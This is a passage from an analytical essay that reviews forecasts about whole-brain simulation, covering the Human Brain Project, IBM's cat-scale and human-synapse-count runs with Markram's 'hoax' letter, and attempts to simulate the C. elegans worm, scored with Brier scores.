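The HBP also developed two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose hardware imitates aspects of how neurons work. Researchers can use both through EBRAINS. A spin-off company is selling the second generation of SpiNNaker and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

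The medical work includes a model called the Virtual Epileptic Patient, which could help surgeons decide which tissue to remove to stop a patient's seizures. Researchers use MRI scans to divide the patient's brain into regions and estimate how strongly the regions connect. They give each region a small set of equations that can switch between normal and seizure activity, and they fit the equations to recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. They then use the fitted model to identify where the seizures probably start.

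*Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* reports that the model reached a precision of 0.6 in a test on 53 past patients, meaning that doctors had also marked about six in ten of the regions it marked. Because the doctors may be wrong, this agreement cannot show that the model improves surgery. The EPINOV trial, which began in June 2019 and recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals, is meant to test that. In July 2024, Pipa and colleagues expected results within months, but the results do not appear to be public yet. *Multimodal artificial intelligence in epilepsy*, a recent review, still describes the model as being in prospective trials.

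The HBP's best-known medical model contains no individual neurons. Markram had argued for modelling the brain from its cells up, but a surgeon choosing between brain regions may not need that level of detail.

The project's cellular models cover only parts of the brain. One reconstruction of CA1, a part of the hippocampus important for memory, has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A human brain has roughly 17,000 times as many neurons. The HBP did not deliver a model of the whole mouse brain by 2020 either.

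The computers were also late. Markram had expected exascale machines around 2020, but the project's closing brochure gives 2024 and 2025 for the first two European ones. In the same brochure, the HBP's leaders call large-scale, detailed brain simulation the project's "original aim" and say that achieving it requires better access to supercomputers. So they still had the aim in 2023 but no longer gave a date for achieving it.

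### How the goal changed and the miss disappeared

Pipa and colleagues, five scientists whom the Commission asked to assess the HBP, treated the project's specific objective as building a shared digital infrastructure for brain research. By that standard the HBP did well, exceeding its targets on nine of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. In their summary, the scientists also praise the atlas, the neuromorphic machines and the epilepsy model, but do not mention the 2020 and 2024 dates.

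Frégnac, who stayed in the project until the end, wanted it to explain how the brain works. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he said in 2023, and he called the project's output "fragmented and mosaic-like". Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the protest letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. The panel would probably agree with some of this, since its members accept that the human brain is still not fully understood and that models linking its smallest parts to behaviour are at an early stage.

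Both judgments can be true, since a project can build a useful service without explaining the brain. But neither side was mainly assessing whether the HBP had simulated a human brain on time, because many critics had never thought that goal sensible and the defenders no longer considered it their goal.

Some defenders say that a complete simulation of the human brain was never the HBP's goal. Destexhe (2021), a founding member, wrote in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that the HBP and Blue Brain were "very different in scope". Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, wrote that building a brain from the bottom up was Markram's vision and that the HBP's aims were much broader. The 2012 goal statement supports them, but Pasini's dates and the framework agreement, which came from the funder and the project's own plans, do not. Katrin Amunts, the scientific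 director from 2016, welcomed the 2024 review in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* by saying that the vision had been to change "the way neuroscience is done". Twelve years earlier, Markram had told the public that the goal was a complete simulation of the human brain.

Dropping the simulation goal was reasonable. The mediators had asked for achievable objectives, and spending eight more years on a plan they found non-credible would have been worse. But the change also meant that nobody had to report missing the original goal. The new managers had not made the old promise, and each new grant came with its own objectives. By the time the original dates arrived, the project's official targets no longer included the simulation.

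The choice of goal can change a forecast's score even when the forecast and the facts about the project stay the same. Suppose that in January 2014 Ana gave a 10% chance that the HBP would achieve its goal. If the goal is Markram's cellular-level simulation, the project failed and her Brier score is 0.01. If it is the infrastructure that Pipa and colleagues describe, the project succeeded and her score is 0.81.

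A forecast with a fixed date is still hard to judge if the event is vague. Pasini spoke of simulating "the whole human brain" by 2024 without saying in how much detail. Pipa and colleagues describe a "full brain simulation" from the HBP's last phase that reproduces different states of consciousness, but its software models whole brain regions rather than single cells. A lenient judge could count that as Pasini's milestone, reached on time. A judge could record a miss only if someone had specified "at the cellular level" in 2014 and kept that criterion when the project changed its own.

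## IBM's cat brain and other supercomputer records

While Markram was promising to simulate a human brain, the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha led a rival group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California. The group ran a model the size of half a mouse's cortex, then "rat-scale" and "cat-scale" models, and in 2012 a model with about as many synapses as a human brain. It published the size of every model, so outsiders can check its milestones much more easily than those of the Human Brain Project. But none of the models behaved like the animal it was named after.

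### From half a mouse cortex to a human synapse count

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time | Neuron model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a mouse cortex, February 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Blue Gene/L, 4,096 processors | 10 | Point |
| "Rat-scale", November 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | Blue Gene/L, 32,768 processors | 9 | Point |
| "Cat-scale", November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | 83 to 1,000 | Point |
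| Human synapse count, November 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Blue Gene/Q, 1,572,864 cores | 1,542 | Simplified for a chip |

The dates are those of the announcements, and the two 2007 slowdowns assume that each neuron fires once a second on average.

The first model was smaller than the label "mouse-scale" suggests. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) compared the model's 8 million neurons with one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex. A whole mouse brain has almost nine times as many neurons as the model.

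IBM ran the first three models on a simulator called C2. In the 2007 runs, C2 updated the state of each neuron every millisecond of model time, but it updated a synapse only when the neuron on one side of it fired. This saved a lot of computation because neurons are silent most of the time. The synapses could also learn, growing stronger or weaker depending on which of their two neurons fired first.

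Synapses took up nearly all the memory. Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, calculated that a rat-scale model would fit on the larger Blue Gene/L only if the software used no more than 16 bytes per synapse. Memory also limited the later models. Dividing each machine's memory by the number of synapses gives about 20 bytes for the first run, 18 for the rat, 17 for the cat and 11 for the 2012 run. The team roughly filled whatever computer it had, so the animal it named depended mainly on how much memory was available. Modha told TechNewsWorld that cat scale was the best the available supercomputer allowed.

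The cat-scale run won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, in a special category. Published accounts differ somewhat on the simulation's size and even more on its speed. IBM's press release (2009) gave 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, while *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) gave 1.62 billion and 8.61 trillion for the largest model. The press release called the simulation "near real-time", but Modha's page put it at 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and in one place at 83 times slower. *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* (Adee, 2009) reported that the computer needed 500 seconds to simulate five.

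In the 2012 run, IBM instead used software to test the design of a brain-inspired chip before building it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was paying IBM to develop the chip, with the long-term goal of an architecture with $10^{10}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses. *1014* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012), whose title stands for $10^{14}$, simulated about 2 billion of the chip's small processing cores on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The run covered half a second of model time, which took about 13 minutes at the reported slowdown.

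IBM's simulation reached the human brain's synapse count by using six times as many neurons, each with far too few connections. It had only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with about 8,000 in IBM's own rat model.

### Why a model can match a brain's size and not its function

Modha was open about how simple his simulated neurons were. He called them phenomenological models, meaning that their equations imitate a neuron's firing without representing its causes. Such models may be good enough for many purposes, since nobody knows how much detail matters, but one cannot tell from the number of neurons whether the equations are good enough.

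The wiring was a bigger problem. It was synthetic in the first run and a random graph in the rat-scale run. For the cat, the team used a statistical map based on studies of real cat cortex. The map gives the likelihood that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another, and the software uses those likelihoods to draw the individual connections at random. Different random numbers would produce a network with the same statistics but almost entirely different connections. Wiring also differs between real cats, but development and learning have shaped each cat's connections to work together.

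Finally, Terry Sejnowski pointed out in Scientific American that neither Modha's simulation nor Markram's Blue Brain had sensory inputs or motor outputs. He thought their activity looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than the behaviour of a cat. In one demonstration, IBM stimulated the cat-scale model with an image of the company's logo and filmed the activity spreading through the layers of cortex. The team noted that the model was not learning the logo.

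Modha reported that the activity spread in patterns similar to those in experiments on real brains, and that the model moved between active and quiet periods as a resting brain does. This is weak evidence that the model functioned like a brain, because very different networks can produce such patterns. In October 2005, more than a year before IBM's first run, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating a network with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. It also produced brain-like rhythms.

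Izhikevich's run is probably the best reason to distrust neuron counts. He used a cluster of just 27 processors, and each second of model time took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes his comment on the run, "Why did I do that?" The model had more neurons than a human brain and ran in the same year that Blue Brain began, but it brought nobody noticeably closer to a working brain.

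### Markram's letter and IBM's defence

On 23 November 2009, five days after the cat announcement, Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to many reporters. He called the work a "scam" and a "hoax" in the letter, according to Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*.

Markram was not a neutral judge. IBM had been his partner in Blue Brain since 2005, Modha was now his competitor within IBM, and Markram had made his own ten-year promise at TED four months earlier. His arguments are still worth considering, and they fall into two groups.

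The first group concerned biology. In the copy of the letter that jbenet (2012) posted online, Markram complained that IBM had used point neurons with no branches, no detailed ion channels and "totally trivial synapses". He wrote that the result was "light years away from a cat brain" and that calling it a cat simulation was unethical. He was right that the model was nowhere near a cat's brain, but his own project had not established whether it needed branches and ion channels.

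The second group concerned computing, and he overreached. He wrote that it was "no big deal to simulate a billion points interacting" on a big enough computer, and that existing programs, including one called NEST, could do the same immediately. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. His opinion carries some weight because his university was working for IBM's competitors in the DARPA programme, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explains. NEST did run a network slightly larger than IBM's in 2013, but its developers had to create new data structures to do it, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013).

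IBM does not seem to have published a formal reply. Its best defence is what Modha had already been saying. In 2007 he answered the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" with "No", adding that the model "most certainly does not sniff cheese yet". The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) reports that, before the 2009 announcement, he told a reporter the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". According to IEEE Spectrum, he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain, telling them it was a "cat-SCALE simulation". The Gordon Bell Prize rewards achievements in computing, so the judges did not have to accept that he had simulated a cat's brain.

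I think this clears Modha of fraud, but it doesn't fully clear IBM of misleading people. IBM opened its press release by announcing "significant progress" towards a computer that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition". It didn't warn readers there that the model had none of those abilities. The warnings were on Modha's blog, which the release referred readers to for technical details.

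Many people heard only the bolder version. TechRadar's *IBM's latest supercomputer is cleverer than a cat* (2009) was a typical headline, and Discover wrote that the simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat". Two years later, Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, wrote that the group had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. That description omitted the word "scale" and the fact that the models covered only the cortex and, for the cat, the thalamus.

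### Seung's argument about the missing wiring

In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book extract published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that Markram's attack on Modha also undermined Markram's own project, Blue Brain. With enough equations, anybody can build a large model and call it a brain. If Modha's model was too unrealistic to count as a cat brain, Markram needed a way to show that his was realistic enough, and Seung thought that Blue Brain lacked a well-defined criterion for success.

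Seung accepted that Blue Brain's neurons were more faithful than IBM's. His main objection was that nobody knew how to connect the neurons, because nobody had a connectome of the cortex. If the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too, however faithful its neurons were. Blue Brain's touch-based wiring relied on Peters' rule, which treats connections as random. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung expected many more.

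The objection applies even more strongly to IBM's models, which matched the numbers of neurons and synapses in a cortex but lacked detailed neurons and a measured connectome. The fly study by Minnick and colleagues later gave the objection experimental support, because their simulated fly rarely found an odour after they shuffled its wiring.

A connectome alone would not be enough either. Seung pointed to the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring was known but whose neurons nobody could model well. He proposed that a brain simulation needs a connectome plus a good model of each type of neuron. There may be some hope of meeting this requirement, because a human brain probably has far fewer types than neurons, and one model could serve every neuron of a type. He warned that such a simulation could still fail, because real brains grow and remove connections, which Markram's and Modha's models did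 not do, and because some transmitter molecules drift away from the synapse and affect distant neurons that a wiring map would not show as connected to it.

Modha conceded much of this. He wrote in 2009 that neuroscience could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system". He hoped a large simulator would help researchers find one by letting them test different wirings. That is a reasonable use for the tool, but it means the cat-scale run came before the discovery that would have justified calling it a cat brain.

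### IBM's date for a human-scale run

IBM later gave a date for a human-scale simulation, but in 2007 Modha had estimated only the hardware. The human cortex has about 400 times as many neurons as the rat-scale model, so he multiplied the computer's speed and memory by 400 and got 36.8 petaflops ($3.68 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second) and 3.2 petabytes. This was optimistic, because scaling the machine and the model by the same factor leaves the simulation as slow as before.

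In November 2009 he added a year. With a computer of one exaflop ($10^{18}$ operations a second) and 4 petabytes of memory, he wrote, a near real-time human-scale simulation "may become possible" in 2019. The exaflop follows from the cat-scale run, which by his account covered 4.5% of the human cortex at 1/83 of real speed on a machine of 0.5 petaflops:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 83}{0.045} \approx 920\ \text{petaflops}$$

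That is close to one exaflop. He got the year by extrapolating the growth in speed of the world's fastest supercomputers by another decade. Sejnowski noticed that Markram's ten-year forecast also ended in 2019. Markram was predicting a very different event, though, because his simulated brain was supposed to talk.

The forecast did well on size but badly on speed. In 2009 IBM put the human cortex at about 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. The Sequoia run simulated well over that number of neurons and about two-thirds of the synapses, seven years early, but its neurons were simpler than the forecast assumed. Fischetti had reported that IBM hoped to connect the necessary 880,000 processors by 2019, and Sequoia had nearly twice that many cores in 2012.

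The Sequoia run, however, was 1,542 times slower than real time. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, became the first supercomputer to officially reach an exaflop. The 2019 date for a near real-time run was therefore at least three years too early. Modha had written "may" and given no probability, so it is impossible to say how badly his forecast should score.

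Still, this was a much better forecast than Markram's. It specified the size of the model, the speed, the computer and the year, and it relied on a hardware trend that had held for well over a decade. It also required no discoveries about the brain, because it included no claims about what the model would do.

### Records since 2012

In 2013, researchers from Japan and Germany used the NEST software to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer in Kobe. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. Gizmodo reported that the team had connected the synapses at random, and according to Medical Design Briefs, the team wanted to test the limits of the software and the machine.

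OIST, a Japanese institute that took part, called this the largest "general" neuronal network simulation to date and said that it beat the previous record by 6% in neurons and 16% in synapses. Those margins roughly fit a comparison with IBM's cat-scale run. The record holds only if the Sequoia run of the year before is excluded, since that run had about 300 times as many neurons as the K computer's. OIST presumably excluded it with the word "general" because IBM had simulated a particular chip design.

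Markus Diesmann of Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, who led the K computer team, predicted that exascale computers would make it possible to simulate the whole brain at the level of single cells, and he hoped to have such machines within a decade (Medical Xpress, 2014). The hardware arrived roughly on schedule, with Frontier in 2022 and Jülich's own exascale machine, JUPITER, in 2025. In 2024, the Fudan team simulated as many neurons as the human brain has, though far more slowly than real time. *CerebroSim*, from September 2026, describes a simulator for 100 trillion synapses on a newer supercomputer, LineShine.

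Other researchers have used their computing power to add detail instead. In a run presented in 2025, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a whole mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, using 145,728 computing nodes. IBM's first run had simulated almost as many neurons on 4,096 processors. Per neuron, the Fugaku simulation used a few thousand times as much computing speed as IBM's cat-scale run. Yet a ranking by neuron count would put it far below both the cat-scale run, which had about 180 times as many neurons, and the network that Izhikevich ran on 27 processors in 2005.

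Announcements of new hardware can be even harder to interpret. In December 2023 Western Sydney University said that DeepSouth, a brain-inspired computer, would be running by April 2024 and would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, about the university's estimate of the rate in a human brain. That target concerns the machine's speed, and could be met without anyone having a model of a brain to run on it.

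### One run, two answers

Researchers have largely reached human scale by the standard that Modha's team set for itself. They have run models with more neurons than a human brain, and models with a synapse count within the range estimated for a human brain. Nobody has built the computer that the headlines described, one with the abilities of a cat, let alone a person.

The Sequoia run shows how much a forecast's outcome can depend on the wording of the question. Suppose that in November 2009 a forecaster was asked whether, within ten years, anyone would run a neural network model with at least $10^{14}$ synapses, and whether anyone would simulate a human brain. The run had $1.37 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, so the answer to the first question is yes, with seven years to spare. Judged by the same run, the answer to the second is no, since IBM wrote in its own report that "we have not built a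 biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain".

The first question has a clear answer only because it includes a number. If the wording had been "as many synapses as a human brain", the judge would have had to choose an estimate. Wong and colleagues cite two from standard books on neurons and synapses, 60 trillion and 240 trillion, and the run meets only the lower one.

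## Simulating the 302-neuron worm

Nobody has yet built a simulation that behaves like *C. elegans*, though the worm ought to be the easiest whole-brain milestone to reach. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after tracing its neurons through electron-microscope images, and simulating 302 neurons takes little computing power. IBM had the computing power to simulate a cat's cortex but no map of its connections, whereas worm modellers have had both for decades.

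The clearest forecasts in the history of brain simulation are also about the worm, because in 2011 one of the researchers attached probabilities to his dates.

### Nemaload's forecasts and their scores

By 2011, three groups had tried to build a complete simulated worm. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, planned in the late 1990s to include every neuron, synapse and sense, but it never published a paper on the simulation. The Perfect C. elegans Project released an initial report in 1998 and apparently went no further. Hiroshima University's Virtual C. elegans project got further, producing a simulated worm around 2004 that backed away when poked on the head. The blogger Jeff Kaufman reviewed these attempts in *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elegans* (2011), a LessWrong post, and became much more pessimistic about emulating humans.

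David Dalrymple, who was starting a worm project called Nemaload at MIT, replied in the comments. He expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be "extremely surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Another reader asked him for a forecast to register on the prediction-recording site PredictionBook. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist on 1 January 2020. A third reader gave a 90% chance that there would be no whole-brain emulation of the worm by 2015.

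| Forecast | Probability given to success | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, by June 2014 | 76% | No simulation | 0.58 |
| Dalrymple, by January 2020 | 99.8% | No simulation | 0.996 |
| Sceptical reader, by 2015 | 10% | No emulation | 0.01 |
| Coin toss, any date | 50% | | 0.25 |

A score of 0.996 is almost the worst possible. But both of Dalrymple's forecasts concern the same problem, so they are closer to one mistake than to two independent ones.

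The mistake is easiest to see by combining the two numbers. Dalrymple left a 24% chance of missing the 2014 date and only a 0.2% chance of missing the 2020 date. So if he missed the first date, his chance of success in the next five and a half years was

$$\frac{0.998 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} \approx 99.2\%$$

In other words, he thought a miss in 2014 would almost certainly mean a short delay, not that the problem was much harder than he believed. When a reader objected, he split the remaining 0.2% into 0.04% for some event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% for the worm being so hard that it took eight years. He agreed that his estimate was probably an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and added that knowing about the fallacy "does not make it go away".

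The sceptical reader used the outside view. He wrote that PhD students tend to be wildly optimistic in their first year or two, and that Dalrymple would probably have enough to graduate after five or six years without coming close to his original goal. The three earlier projects would have supported a similar probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to their record of no successes in three attempts, which gives $(0+1)/(3+2) = 20\%$ and a Brier score of 0.04.

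Dalrymple never defined "complete" or "functional". When the reader who wanted to register the forecasts pointed this out, Dalrymple answered that his own test was whether the result felt satisfying to him. A borderline case could have caused a dispute, but nobody built one. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* reports that Larson, who co-founded the rival worm project OpenWorm, said no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. The 2021 review *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* states that nobody recorded the forecasts on PredictionBook. However, the original thread links to both entries, and a later comment reports that the site's users judged the forecasts wrong.

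Kaufman later proposed a much better test in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014). Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, then scan and simulate them. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, the scan must have captured something specific to that worm. He also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn.

### What the wiring map leaves out

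Dalrymple understood that the connectome was far from a simulation. He compared it to a circuit diagram from which someone has erased every component symbol and "left only the wires". An engineer with such a diagram would know that two points were connected, but not whether a resistor or a transistor sat between them.

For the worm, the missing components include the following:

- **Signs.** In 2011 the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth wrote to Kaufman that nobody knew whether many of the worm's synapses were excitatory or inhibitory.
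- **Weights.** Synapse counts are only a rough substitute for them.
- **Thresholds and membrane properties.** Two neurons with the same inputs can respond differently.
- **Learning rules.** Worms can learn that a certain temperature means food. They do so without growing new neurons, so Kaufman inferred that their connection weights must change.
- **Signals outside the wiring.** Some chemical messengers reach neurons that share no synapse with the sender.

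Researchers usually work around these gaps by choosing a behaviour and having an algorithm search for parameter values that produce it. The Hiroshima team did this for the worm's response to being poked. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), a fuller version of his post, Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating" because the weights came from the search rather than from measurements of a worm.

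A small invented circuit shows what can go wrong. Suppose a touch neuron T drives a motor neuron M directly, and also drives an interneuron I that connects to M. If the responses simply add up, a touch of strength 1 produces the motor signal

$$m = w_{TM} + w_{TI}\,w_{IM}$$

Suppose $m = 1$ in the living worm. One model sets the weights to $w_{TM} = 2$, $w_{TI} = 1$ and $w_{IM} = -1$, so the interneuron inhibits the motor neuron. Another sets them to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the interneuron excites it. Both models have the right wiring and exactly reproduce the worm's response to a touch. But removing the interneuron doubles the response to 2 in the first model and halves it to 0.5 in the second. At least one model must be wrong, and testing more ordinary touches would not show which.

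Larson described the same problem in a real model. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but it cannot make the worm switch to crawling backwards without retraining. Even after retraining, nobody would know whether the model reversed as often as a real worm, or for the same reasons.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026) reports that researchers used a neural network based on the worm's connectome to control the simulated body of a fruit fly. If deep learning can make the wiring of a legless worm control walking on six legs, then lifelike movement from a trained model is weak evidence that the model works like the animal whose wiring it uses.

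Minnick and colleagues' shuffling test on the fly showed that wiring still carries some information about function, although their model did include the sign of each connection. For the worm, Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, turned connectomes into fixed artificial networks, trained only a small output layer on top of them, and compared them with randomised networks of the same size. The randomised networks often did better on the benchmark tasks. This suggests that a modeller who replaces the worm's own neurons with generic ones cannot expect much from the wiring, but it doesn't show that the wiring is unimportant to the worm, because the tasks were not things a worm does.

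### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm began with a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the engineer Giovanni Idili made a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, took up the idea. By early 2011 they had assembled a team of volunteers to build a realistic, open-source simulation of the complete worm, including its body.

Larson wanted the simulated worm to behave realistically, and he also wanted researchers to be able to match its internal activity to measurements from a real worm. He doubted that simple point neurons would be enough, so OpenWorm used detailed equations for the currents through each neuron's membrane and planned to simplify them only after the model worked. Markram had reasoned in much the same way at Blue Brain, and this approach makes OpenWorm's finishing date just as hard to predict.

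Other scientists thought it was too early to start. Hayworth passed on advice from David Hall, who had helped collect the wiring data, that nobody should spend time simulating the worm with the existing datasets. Larson argued that missing signs were "known unknowns", for which modellers could put in provisional values and correct them later. He also argued that experimenters could use a working framework to decide which measurements to make next. This is a good argument for building the software, but the software could not supply the measurements, which turned out to be the slow part.

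In 2014 news sites reported that researchers had uploaded a worm into a robot. Kaufman looked into the model, which an OpenWorm contributor had built, and found that it seemed to set every connection to either +1 or −1. The robot could do some things a worm does, but it could not learn, and its weights did not come from any particular worm. A year later Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. In 2025 Asterisk concluded that a lack of data had kept the project from making substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in the previous ten years.

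The software has nevertheless been useful. *c302*, OpenWorm's program for generating worm circuits at different levels of detail, is one of the test environments in *EurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries. In six of its problems, an agent can inject current into simulated neurons, cut connections and change synaptic weights. Many of the simulated worm's parameters are guesses, so an agent's discoveries are about the model, and someone would still have to check them in a living worm.

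The most ambitious recent model is BAAIWorm, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published in 2024. It connects detailed neuron models to a three-dimensional body in a simulated environment, so that movement changes what the worm senses, which then changes its movement. A former worm researcher writes in *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) that it has 136 of the 302 neurons, can only zigzag forwards and does not learn. That is 45% of the neurons, half the 90% threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) also treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

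### The case that the tools now exist

In 2025, two articles argued that simulating the worm had become realistic. The *Asterisk* essay attributes the earlier failures to timing. When OpenWorm and Nemaload began, researchers usually measured a neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it, and they could do this for only about three neurons at once. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers developed much brighter calcium indicators and microscopes that scan living tissue with a sheet of light, which is faster and gentler than scanning it point by point. Together these let researchers watch neurons throughout the worm's brain in real time. The essay proposes recording thousands of worms and using machine learning to find the equations and parameters that best explain their activity.

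Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, agree that the tools now work at the scale of the whole worm, but they put more weight on intervention. They propose activating each neuron in turn with light (optogenetics) while recording all the others, to learn how it affects them, including whether it excites or inhibits them. They would then map the wiring and molecules of the same animals by swelling the preserved tissue until a microscope could resolve the details. To check a model, they would remove an ion channel from it and compare the result with a worm genetically engineered to lack that channel.

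This is the better plan, because recordings alone are often not enough to distinguish the two kinds of model in the touch example. Measuring everything in the same worms also matters. Boyden and Körding point out that existing data on wiring, genes and activity come from different worms, and even genetically identical worms differ in speed and habits.

Dalrymple proposed a very similar approach in 2011. He wanted to perturb single neurons thousands of times with light, record the effects, and use a statistical model to choose the next experiment. He largely understood what the problem required but badly underestimated how long it would take.

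The best existing dataset of this kind is the atlas of signals in the worm's head that often contradicted the wiring map, and it shows how much work remains. Andrew Leifer and his team spent seven years on it, from conception to completion, and made nearly 10,000 stimulations, according to Medical Xpress (2023). *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), which still relies on these measurements, counts 188 head neurons and 23,264 pairs in which the team stimulated one neuron and measured the other, whether or not it responded. That covers about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. For the whole nervous system, the share is

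$$\frac{23{,}264}{302 \times 301} \approx 26\%$$

Even a complete table of pairs would not be a complete model, because neurons can have different effects in combination, and those effects can change as the worm learns.

Neither 2025 article gives a finishing date. However, Gal Haspel, a computational neuroscientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, estimates that a similar plan involving some 20 laboratories would require up to ten years, tens of millions of dollars and 100,000 to 200,000 worms. His forecast is more careful than Dalrymple's because it includes the number of animals and the cost. Still, as the former worm researcher remarks, every five years somebody seems to expect a full simulation within the next decade.

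### Would a million dollars have been enough?

Dalrymple abandoned Nemaload in 2012, long before either deadline. He later wrote that with "$1 million seed" he would not have had to cancel it when he did. By this account, the forecasts failed because hardly anyone funded the work, and we can learn little from their failure about how hard it is to simulate a worm.

A fair amount of evidence supports this. Larson complained in 2011 that government agencies had very little interest in funding methods for determining whether the worm's synapses are excitatory or inhibitory, although such methods existed. OpenWorm relied on scattered volunteers. A project that lasts about a year is hardly long enough to test whether its method works.

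But Dalrymple claimed only that the money would have kept the project going, not that it would have been enough to finish. Leifer's team took seven years to measure the head alone, and Haspel's cost estimate is at least $10 million, even with the better microscopes of the 2020s. Some of the tools that *Asterisk* describes as essential did not exist until after the 2014 deadline. With a million dollars, Dalrymple might have produced something like Leifer's atlas several years earlier. A complete simulation would still have been very unlikely by June 2014, and unlikely even by 2020.

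The defence doesn't improve his Brier scores either. His forecast that a simulation would exist was not conditional on funding, and running out of money is one of the most common reasons small projects fail. A forecast conditional on funding would have no score, because the condition was never met.

The lack of funding matters more for what other people should infer from the delay. Forty years of failure is weaker evidence that the problem is nearly impossible than it sounds, because only a handful of people worked on it for long stretches of that time, and the most relevant measurements began to arrive only recently.

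### Kaufman's extrapolation to humans

Kaufman drew the opposite conclusion from Dalrymple. He thought the slow progress on worms meant that human emulation was centuries away, and he showed his arithmetic. People had been trying to simulate the worm for at least 15 years, and he expected them to need about ten more. He guessed that the worm required 1/100 as much discovery and innovation as a human. Early successes might then attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold:

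$$T = \frac{100}{10} \times (15 + 10) = 250 \text{ years}$$

He warned that there were "huge uncertainties", but concluded that he didn't expect anyone to upload a human this century.

In the LessWrong thread he had counted from the 1986 wiring map instead, which gave 25 years of past work and a total of 350. The choice of starting point therefore moved his answer by a century. The other inputs matter even more:

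| Change to Kaufman's inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 250 years |
| Count past work from 1986 | 350 years |
| Humans need 10 times the worm's innovation | 25 years |
| Humans need 1,000 times the worm's innovation | 2,500 years |
| No speed-up from extra researchers | 2,500 years |

Nobody had measured the factor of 100. When a reader challenged it, Kaufman pointed out that worms are transparent, thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, and limited in what they can learn, so methods that work on them may fail on people. Those are good reasons to think humans are harder to simulate, but not to choose 100 over 10 or 1,000. He admitted the evidence was not strong.

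His count of past work also treats 15 calendar years as 15 years of steady effort, even though the projects were small and mostly short-lived. If funding was the main bottleneck, the formula counts a lack of money as evidence that the science is hard. Each extra year of waiting for a worm simulation also adds ten years to the predicted human date, even if the delay happens because nobody is working on the worm.

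One of his inputs was a forecast, made in November 2011, that a worm simulation would "probably" exist within ten years. None existed by November 2021. If "probably" means about 70%, his Brier score is 0.49, which is better than Dalrymple's for either date but worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. He gave no probability for his conclusion about humans. It can't be confirmed until the century ends, though a successful upload before then would refute it.

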